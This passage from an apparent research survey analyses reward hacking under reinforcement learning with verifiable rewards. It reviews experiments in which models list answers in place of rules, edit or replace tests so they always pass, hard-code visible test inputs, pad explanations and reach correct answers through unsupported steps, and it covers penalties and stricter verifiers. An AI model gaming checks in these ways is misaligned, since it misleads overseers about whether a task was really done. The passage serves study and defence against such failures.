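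Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, and their guarantee applies to total rewards. In the padded solution from earlier, the average step score is 0.72. Subtracting it leaves each restatement with 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, or 0.90 for all five. Because the padding raises the average, the total for the original five steps falls by exactly 0.90. But an algorithm that credits each step only with later rewards would not count that loss against the padding, so it would rate continuing with the restatements above stopping, even though the totals are equal.

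### Is the sum part of the specification?

One could reply that a badly summed bonus is a specification error like any other. Training raises a single number, and a sum and a minimum assign different numbers to the same response, so choosing the sum amounts to giving credit for length. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking fits this view because it compares total rewards, regardless of how they came about. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards with several components and calls hacking "a property of the aggregate, not of any individual channel". *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats aggregation as a separate cause, on the grounds that a fixed weighted sum can produce shortcuts even when each component is valid.

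The reply is convincing for most of the cases above. Fan and colleagues gave the reward at the end of the response in both runs, so its position cannot explain why the average failed and the minimum worked. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the PRM correctly gave the empty steps low scores. The mistake was to count a score of 0.12 as a gain. Deciding what a useless step should earn is part of deciding how much credit to give.

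However, accepting the reply makes the claim that specification matters more than reward type less informative. If the specification includes the checks, their weights, the zero point and the formula that combines them, any failure that comes from rewarding the wrong responses is a specification failure by definition. Developers would also have to test the complete reward, because the total can favor the wrong responses even when each step check is sound. Gao and colleagues did this by adding repeated or meaningless steps to correct solutions and comparing the totals. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should also include truncated and empty responses.

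Reward assignment here means only how a response's total reward is spread over its steps. If two rewards give every response the same total, the best policy is the same under both, but training may not find it under both. Cheng and colleagues found a related failure when they changed the baseline, the average that training subtracts from the rewards. For each step in a response, one version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses. If that average is 0.1, a five-step response loses 0.5, while a one-step response with the same total reward loses 0.1. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step. The verifier's scores and the rule for combining them had not changed, so the failure came from how the algorithm distributed credit.

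An experiment could separate the formula from the position of the reward with three versions of the same training run:

| Version | Total reward | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sum of step scores | At the end |
| B | Sum of step scores | Each score at its own step |
| C | Lowest step score | At the end |

If A and B both lead to padding and C does not, the formula is responsible, but if only B does, the cause is where the reward is given. Cheng and colleagues gave rewards at the steps in both their versions, and Fan and colleagues gave them at the end in both theirs, so neither compared A with B. To rule out errors by a learned PRM, the step scores would have to come from an exact check, such as the one available for access-control policies. Running all three versions with both a lenient and a complete check on the final result would also show whether the position of the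 reward matters more when the final check leaves something out, which Teshome's experiment did not show.

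## Answer checks that leave out part of the task

Rewarding only the final answer avoids the problems of adding up step scores, but a model can still hack the reward if a wrong answer passes the check. Teshome did not report a run that combined a lenient verifier with an outcome-only reward. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested that combination on logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They trained the same model twice on final-answer rewards and changed only what the verifier checked.

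### Rules and lists

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each prompt describes some trains by the colour, length and other features of their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels and write it in Prolog, a logic programming language. It is told to give the shortest rule that works. The test set has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with two trains per puzzle at the lowest level and 32 at the highest.

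In a minimal puzzle, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Compare two answers:

- **Rule:** a train is eastbound if it has a red car.
- **List:** train0 is eastbound.

Extensional verification runs the answer on the trains in the prompt and checks that the labels come out right. An answer that just lists train0 as eastbound passes, because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so train1 counts as not eastbound. Isomorphic verification runs the same check after renaming the trains and cars, but not changing their features or directions. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, a rule that trains with a red car are eastbound still works, because t1 has a red car. The list fails because it doesn't mention t1, so Prolog cannot prove that t1 is eastbound.

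| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both trains right | Both trains right |
| List | Both trains right | t1 wrong, t2 right |

Checking labels instead of the wording of the rule makes sense because many differently written rules are equivalent, and a comparison with one reference rule would reject most of them. The 2025 paper described its judge as "perfect", and a label check can indeed run without error, but it can still accept answers that contain no rule.

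Isomorphic verification also leaves out part of the task. A model could replace each name in its list with a full description of that train's cars, and the answer would still pass after the trains were renamed. Neither check enforces the request for the shortest rule or tests the rule on new trains. The isomorphic score is therefore a better but still imperfect proxy for finding the rule.

### Which models took the shortcut

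Helff and colleagues gave the puzzles to 16 model configurations and counted shortcuts, which are answers that passed the extensional check but failed the isomorphic one. The table shows every configuration that produced shortcuts, and two that produced none for comparison. Correct answers are those that passed both checks.

| Model | Correct, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
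|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With the extensional check alone, GPT-5 nano would score about 77% on the hardest puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 finds far more rules.

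Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder. Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the easier half of the levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three-quarters of them, but the other models showed the same pattern.

More computation also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort and 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra computation to exploit the verifier. But GPT-5 mini also correctly solved roughly 250 more puzzles at high effort, up from about 55% to 80% of the total, so most of the extra answers that passed the extensional check were real rules.

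Some shortcuts had the form of a rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains any of several cars it listed by name. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training encourages models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires a rule, so the model wrote its list as one. Either way, a verifier that also checked the form of the answer would not have caught the shortcut.

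Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their comparison between models is weak evidence. Two of their RLVR models, OLMo-3 32B and 7B, took no shortcuts. Neither did the three Ministral 3 models, which they classify as not trained with RLVR. But the developer's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes GRPO training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning for the reasoning versions. For OpenAI's models, Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method. That leaves six RLVR models with published training methods, of which only OLMo-3.1 32B took shortcuts. It had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3 32B, so longer training may have caused the shortcuts, but the effect is small, at 13 answers in 1,000.

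### Changing only the check

The two training runs are much better evidence. In each run, Helff and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One run used the extensional verifier and the other used the isomorphic one. Helff and colleagues scored the answers from both runs with both verifiers, out of a maximum of 10.

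With the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If every answer earns either 0 or 10, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

In both runs, the model received one reward for its final answer, so the position of the reward cannot explain the difference. The shortcut also appeared without being demonstrated, whereas in the last-pair experiment SFT had taught the model to copy the hint. A loose check can therefore lead to reward hacking under an outcome reward. Helff and colleagues never varied the position of the reward, so the two runs do not show that the check matters more than the position. They also ran each version only once, on one kind of puzzle.

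Helff and colleagues call the result reward hacking. It falls just short of the strict definition because the isomorphic score stopped rising but did not fall. The model learned to exploit the verifier without getting worse at finding rules. Accuracy similarly levelled off under the tolerant arithmetic verifier.

### When the model can edit the test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of reward hacking with *Countdown-Code*, an environment in which they could measure the true reward exactly. In a Countdown puzzle, the player must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the test, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. The training verifier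 does not check whether the model has changed the puzzle or the test.

The goal of one puzzle was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to find a solution, changed the target to 175, and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A seven-billion-parameter model replaced the test with one that always passed.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO. When they started reinforcement learning directly, two models learned to cheat, and one ended up cheating about 60% of the time. The other six got better at the puzzles despite the loophole.

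They then added SFT before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after SFT, but cheating emerged during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as cheating spread, so this is reward hacking in the strict sense. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after the same SFT.

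With the cheating examples removed from the SFT data, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed near zero under the same faulty verifier, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any version of the experiment. The verifier still rewarded cheating, but whether the model learned to cheat depended on its starting policy, in line with the theory of Moya and colleagues. A loose specification is therefore not enough to predict reward hacking.

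Khalifa and colleagues also changed the specification so that a cheat earned 1 − p instead of 1, with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They used the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had been exposed to the cheating examples. The verifier can detect cheating in this environment by comparing the returned files with the originals. All three penalties brought the cheating rate below 20% while the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties worked better.

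GRPO's arithmetic suggests why the size matters. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct solutions, four cheats and two failures:

| Penalty | Reward for a cheat | Group average | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Reinforced |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Discouraged |

If no response in the group solves the puzzle, a cheating response still gets a higher reward than a failed one under either penalty, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the penalty's effect on the advantage. On puzzles that the model can never solve, cheating would still be the best option even under the largest of these penalties.

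Telling the model not to modify the test worked less well. It stopped most of the cheating, but the stricter of two wordings drove the true reward to zero and the milder one left it at around 40%.

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both stages of training, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rates after training were 10% to 14%.

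The models often cheated by writing code that recognised the visible inputs, for example returning 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], instead of rewriting the test as they had before. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests, not one particular trick. The prompt may have encouraged the cheating, since it told the models that only passing the test counted. Another language model decided which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. Training with the penalty also reduced cheating on these tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

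### Better verdicts, poorer evidence

An answer check can also leave out the work behind the answer. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge how strongly published experiments link a gene to a disease. Clinical experts grade these links from "definitive" to "no known disease relationship", and a standard procedure defines which kinds of evidence count. In the automated version, a supervisor model reads the abstracts of relevant articles and decides which of six assistants should examine each article. Each assistant looks for one kind of evidence, and the supervisor then chooses the grade.

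In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained only the supervisor, not the assistants. The first reward depended on how close the final grade was to the experts' grade. The second gave equal weight to the grade and to whether the supervisor sent the right articles to the right assistants. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the grade, followed by an F1 score for the evidence. The F1 score falls when the system misses evidence that the experts reported or reports evidence that they did not.

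| Supervisor | Untrained | Reward for grade | Reward for grade and assistant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.314 / 0.353 | 0.786 / 0.184 | 0.750 / 0.501 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.195 / 0.417 | 0.732 / 0.392 | 0.732 / 0.520 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 / 0.469 | 0.705 / 0.396 | 0.718 / 0.542 |

With the first reward, grades became far more accurate while the evidence got worse, though only slightly for the 4B model. Whether this is reward hacking depends on how much the evidence matters. If the true reward is a weighted average of the two scores, it falls only when the evidence carries more than about 96% of the weight for the 4B model, or about 74% for the 1.7B model. Clinicians need the evidence to check a grade and revise it when new studies appear, but few would value it that much more than the grade itself. The reward left out the quality of the evidence, and training mostly neglected it while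 improving the grades.

The grades may be less impressive than they look. Accuracy after training was similar for all three model sizes, and the smallest model scored highest under both rewards. A supervisor that answered "definitive" every time would reach similar accuracy if about three-quarters of the test cases had that grade.

Lee and colleagues describe the second reward as process supervision, but their implementation adds the two parts together and gives GRPO a single number for the whole rollout, as in Teshome's process runs. Both versions therefore applied the reward at the same point, and the better evidence came from the change in what the reward checked.

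### Miracle steps

In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that does not support it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They sorted the flaws in the model's solutions that reached the right answer into six types. One type is the miracle step, in which a derivation goes wrong and the right result then appears without justification. In one of their illustrations, a solution derives x = −827 from a wrong equation, and the next line gives the correct x = 73.

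Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers before this training. They had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. This fits memorisation but does not prove it, because some answers may be easier to guess.

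They then trained the same base model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller learned model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. The check changed, but the reward was still one score for the whole solution. Miracle steps in the test solutions fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed working.

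These counts leave out every flawed solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme. They therefore exclude the flaws that the new reward was least able to detect. Human annotators also checked a sample of correct answers from both models, and their labels show a smaller improvement:

| Reward | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 251 | 152 | 38% |
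| Marking scheme | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The model trained on the marking scheme produced more sound solutions, but about as many flawed ones as before.

Mang and colleagues call miracle steps reward hacking. If the true reward counts only correct answers with sound reasoning, that label fits only if training on final answers reduced the number of such solutions. They do not report how often the base model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, so the number of sound solutions may well have risen. Memorised answers would also have been available to the model before reinforcement learning began. On this evidence, sound reasoning was another goal that the reward left out. Counting sound and flawed solutions before training and at several points during it would show whether the final-answer reward made the reasoning worse or only failed to improve it.

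## What happens when an exact process check is made worse on purpose

A program can exactly check a model's reasons for an access-control decision, so researchers can measure whether training makes those reasons worse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model explains why a set of rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program computes which facts about the request determined the decision. The researchers trained the model with this exact check and, in separate runs, with seven weakened versions of it. They also scored every rollout with the exact check. Each verifier gave a single reward for the whole explanation, so the runs differed only in what the verifier checked.

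### Computing the reasons for a decision

The requests come from AI agents asking to use a tool, for example to send an email. Ten features describe each request, including the tool, the user's role and level of authentication, the destination of the data and whether the message contains personal information. Each feature has between two and twelve possible values, which gives 124,416 possible requests. The first matching rule in an ordered list decides each request. A program can run the rules on every possible request and store the decisions in a table.

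To find the reasons for one decision, the program fixes some of the request's features and looks up the decision for every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are a sufficient set. Suppose the list contains only blocking rules, and one of them blocks every email from an intern that contains personal information. When this rule blocks a request, the tool, the role and the personal information form a sufficient set, because the request would be blocked whatever the values of the other seven features. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one feature from it makes it insufficient. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so the program can test them all.

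The model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation. Another program lists the features that the explanation cites. Call that set E. Let M be the minimal sufficient reason that E covers most completely, and let R contain every feature that appears in any minimal sufficient reason. The exact reward combines two measures:

- precision P = |E ∩ R| / |E|, the share of cited features that are relevant;
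- recall C = |E ∩ M| / |M|, the share of one complete reason that the explanation cites.

The reward is the F1 score, 2PC / (P + C), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

This check tests exactly whether an explanation cites the right features, but not whether its sentences connect them correctly. An explanation could name the right features, misdescribe the rule and still receive the full reward. The true reward in this experiment therefore covers only part of what makes an explanation good.

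### Three relevant features, eight cited

Late in one training run, the model explained why the rules had blocked an email. It cited the user's role, the lack of authentication, the access scope, the email tool, personal information, credentials, the public destination and two previous violations. Only three of these eight features were relevant. Precision was 3/8 = 0.375, and recall was 1 because the three made up a complete reason, so the exact score was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 = 0.55. A recall-only verifier would give the same explanation 1.00.

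The table compares this explanation with three others, for a decision that has a single minimal sufficient reason of three features.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall-only score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three relevant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The three and five irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| All ten | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

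The recall-only verifier scores the padded explanation above the incomplete one, while the exact check ranks them in the opposite order. A model can get full recall on every request by citing all ten features, without understanding the rules. Similarly, choosing the strongest regimen satisfies a lenient treatment verifier for every patient.

### Results of the seven weakened checks

The researchers first trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on example explanations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained it for 150 steps with a simple form of GRPO, in groups of eight. They tested it on 96 requests under four rule lists that it had not seen in training. Its true score on this test was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Cells below with two entries show results from two random seeds.

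| Verifier in training | Flaw | True score after training | Features cited, early → late in training | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 / 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9 / 4.0 → 3.8 | 11 / 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667 / 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5 / 5.1 → 8.6 | 68 / 51 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
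| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 / 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3 / 3.9 → 4.5 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 0 |
| Stale rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875 / 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3 / 4.1 → 4.5 | 16 / 4 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some features apart | 0.844 / 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2 / 4.0 → 5.4 | 9 / 12 |
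| LLM judge | May misread what the text cites | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 26 |

The sufficiency verifier measures how close the cited features come to guaranteeing the decision. In the first run, it gave an average score of 0.940 on the test requests, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model padded its explanations with irrelevant features, as the researchers had predicted. The explanations still got shorter, from 65 words to 57, so a length check would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier also led to padding and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692, but 0.692 is too close to 0.731 to establish a fall.

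In the outcome-only run, the true score barely changed because the reward saturated. The prompt already states the decision, so the model could satisfy this verifier by repeating one word, and on 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations earned the same reward. This is an extreme version of an outcome reward, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as mathematics, where the model has to work to find the right answer.

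Noise at 30% lowered the true score about as much as padding did. In the example with three relevant features, noise at that rate would shrink the precise explanation's lead over the padded one from 0.45 to roughly 0.13. A smaller lead explains slower learning but not a drop below the starting score. The drop may happen because misreadings create reward differences in every group, so the model keeps changing even when those differences mean nothing. The training settings also matter a great deal. In an earlier version with a higher learning rate, groups of four and no limit on update size, the run with 15% noise ended at 0.083, and one run fell to 0.401 even with the exact check.

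The other three flaws did little harm. Deleting the most influential rule from one list changes 10% of decisions, and the stale verifiers scored explanations far below their true value. Models trained with them still finished level with the controls, because the missing rule seldom changed which explanations in a group scored higher. The coarse verifier did not distinguish between three flags about the contents of a message. The second run with it ended 0.065 below the controls' average, just outside the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance for calling a flaw harmless.

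Unlike most judges, the LLM judge only listed the features that each explanation cited, and the exact program still decided which were relevant. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that must themselves assess the quality of the reasoning.

### Predicting the damage before training

The researchers also measured each verifier's errors on prepared explanations, without training a model. They wrote complete, partial and padded explanations for 60 requests, and others that stated only the decision, stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features. Selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as one half. The four explanations in the earlier example form six pairs. The recall-only verifier ranks one pair correctly, ties on three and gets two wrong, so its selection error is (0.5 × 3 + 2)/6 = 0.58. On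 the researchers' broader set, it was 0.193.

The second measure is the sign of the average gap, where the gap is the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier is optimistic if the average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. The recall-only verifier in the example is optimistic, with an average gap of +0.21, even though it scores the incomplete explanation too low.

Damage is the average final score of the two exact-check runs, 0.871, minus the final score under the weakened verifier. The researchers fitted

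damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which the rewards within the group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. These are five of the 13 runs behind the fit:

| Verifier | s | u | Fitted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, first seed | 0.209 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
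| Outcome-only | 0.453 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The larger constant means optimistic verifiers did more damage for a given amount of selection error and useful updating. They did not necessarily do more damage overall, since the noisiest verifier did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs. A developer who wanted to use it in advance would need to estimate u from a short pilot run, and that estimate could be too high if the verifier saturates late.

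Optimism itself cannot be the cause of the extra damage. Adding 0.2 to every score from the 30% noise verifier would make it optimistic on average, and the formula would predict more than twice the damage. But training would be identical, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The extra damage probably comes from another difference between the optimistic and pessimistic verifiers. All the optimistic ones had a fixed blind spot, whereas the only pessimistic ones that did much damage were random. The researchers similarly suggest that the harmful optimistic verifiers reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while pessimistic ones mislabel good behaviour and waste the training signal.

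Whether the judge is optimistic or pessimistic also depends on which explanations the researchers measure. It was pessimistic on the prepared texts, but on the model's own explanations at the start of training it gave 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. The researchers had informally expected hacking because of this overestimate. If they had classified the judge as optimistic, the formula would have predicted damage of about 0.13, far more than the 0.01 they observed.

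### What a second implementation confirmed

The researchers then rewrote the training program in another framework and ran it in eight more configurations, some with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten comparisons, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier did worse than its exact-check control and cited more features. The gap in performance was more than two standard errors in seven of the ten. The recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier in the same configuration, 0.122 against 0.083. The constant was again larger for optimistic verifiers, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two constants runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

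The amount of damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused damage of between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. For the first new configuration, the original constants predicted 0.311, but the researchers observed 0.084. They tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training could explain the gap, and none did. More SFT raised the damage for Phi-3.5-mini from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some skill at the task before it can exploit the verifier. These figures compare a run with its control, so damage can also mean that the model improved less than the control, without getting worse.

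Saturation did more harm in one of the new runs, which used a second seed. The outcome-only verifier caused a drop of 0.094, about the same as the sufficiency verifier, although nearly every explanation still earned full reward.

The researchers also converted 14 public access policies into the same format and tested the original models on five of them. The model trained with the sufficiency verifier still padded, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. Some of these policies have only three features. If two of the three are relevant, citing all three gives an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for citing all ten when three are relevant. A padded answer can therefore get a high score even under the exact check when a task has few features.

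Training on the public policies caused no measurable damage under any of the four weakened verifiers. The task was too easy to be a good test, because even the exact check gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps.

### Why studies of noisy verifiers seem to disagree

The damage from 15% noise seems to conflict with a more reassuring result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for a group of programs. Without noise, the model's average reward on validation problems was 0.890. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups lowered that average by less than one percentage point, although the uncertainty at the 20% rate allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

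The two studies' noise rates measure different things. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, of the explanations, while reversing 15% of groups leaves the other 85% unchanged.

Reversing a whole group preserves more information than corrupting single responses. A group reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so if reversals happen with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the original. At p = 20%, it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. An error in a single response changes how responses rank within the group. If one program in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if the verifier also accepts one of the failures, both get +1.73. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues found a final reward of 0.883 when they reversed the verdicts for whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed them for individual programs, compared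 with 0.884 without noise.

These reversals are random, and Plesner and colleagues say they do not represent persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the reward on validation problems peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the validation reward peaked at 0.871, but they ran each judge only once.

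Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which explains most of the disagreement. Random errors occur at a fixed rate for correct answers and a fixed rate for wrong ones, regardless of the question or response, and the model cannot change these rates. Systematic errors depend on some property of the response, so the model can learn to produce or avoid that property. In their arithmetic experiments, systematic acceptance of wrong answers caused the plateaus and collapses, while moderate random noise only delayed learning.

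Systematically rejecting correct answers was much less harmful than accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected answers with a common formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and eventually did about as well as with an exact verifier. When it rejected answers in English, the OLMo model confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Wrong acceptances let a model earn the reward without solving the task, but a model can avoid wrong rejections and still solve it. The exception is a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject, because the model cannot avoid the error and so cannot learn that subject.

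Experiments disagree about which kind of random error is worse. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with independent random errors and concluded that false negatives (rejected correct answers) do more harm than false positives. The programming experiments in *Rate or Fate?* suggested the opposite. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a Youden index of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

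The answer may depend on how often the model is right. Dividing the Youden index by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in *Rate or Fate?*, gives the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one:

| Correct answers | No errors | 20% false positives | 20% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

False positives weaken the signal more on a hard task, because there are many wrong answers to accept by mistake, while false negatives weaken it more on an easy task. The programming model was right only about a fifth of the time even after training without noise, while the larger of the two GSM8K models was right much more often.

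The equations that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results are consistent with this explanation but only weakly support the paper's own conclusion. For the smaller and less accurate model, the equation implies that 30% false positives lower final accuracy by 6 percentage points and 30% false negatives lower it by 2. For the larger model, it implies that the same rate of false positives alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points, and of false negatives alone by 7.8. These gains could easily come from fitting a simple curve to one run per setting, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the apparent benefit of false positives.

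Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that quadrupling the number of rollouts per prompt did not close the gap between noisy and exact verifiers, although theory predicts that random noise only slows learning. Gupta and Joshi explain a similar conflict by noting that the prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. Neither assumption held for Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and made one pass through the data.

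### When a systematic error does no harm

A systematic error can also be harmless even when it favours wrong answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the leaky programming tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points relative to stricter tests. On new problems, the model still did only 0.20 points worse than one trained on the stricter tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. In the largest category of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to learn.

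Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the result depends on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. The accepted wrong answer was different for each problem in one version and the same for all 64 in another, so both versions of the verifier had the same number of errors. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed and ended at 16.0% on average when they were the same.

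The second figure varied widely between seeds, and the median was slightly below the starting value. But the contrast was much larger when Li and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight. The share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first version and rose by about 66 in the second.

The effect occurs because all the problems share the same parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others too, and when the verifier rejects it, it becomes less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer gains on the right one roughly when the fraction of its total probability that falls on problems where the verifier accepts it exceeds the verifier's overall pass rate. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem and the pass rate is 60%. The wrong answer then loses ground if the verifier accepts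 it on half the problems and gains if the verifier accepts it on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

Citation padding fits this account because citing every feature satisfies the recall-only verifier on every request, so no request pushes the model away from it. In contrast, each wrong program that passes a leaky test suite works on only one problem. Li and colleagues propose this account as a hypothesis about earlier studies and have not yet tested it on a language model.

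They tested what this implies for repairing a verifier. They started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared across problems and one specific to that problem, and then removed one kind or the other. Both repairs eliminated the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the problem-specific errors removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

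## Writing the missing constraint into the verifier

Once developers know which error a model exploits, they can add the missing constraint to the verifier. They still have to decide how much reward to give a response that breaks the constraint. Teshome's risk-aware verifier gave 0.3 of the credit to treatment meant for another risk group, but it could have subtracted a fixed amount or withheld the whole reward. These choices can produce different policies even when the verifier detects the same violations.

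### Partial credit, penalties, vetoes and gates

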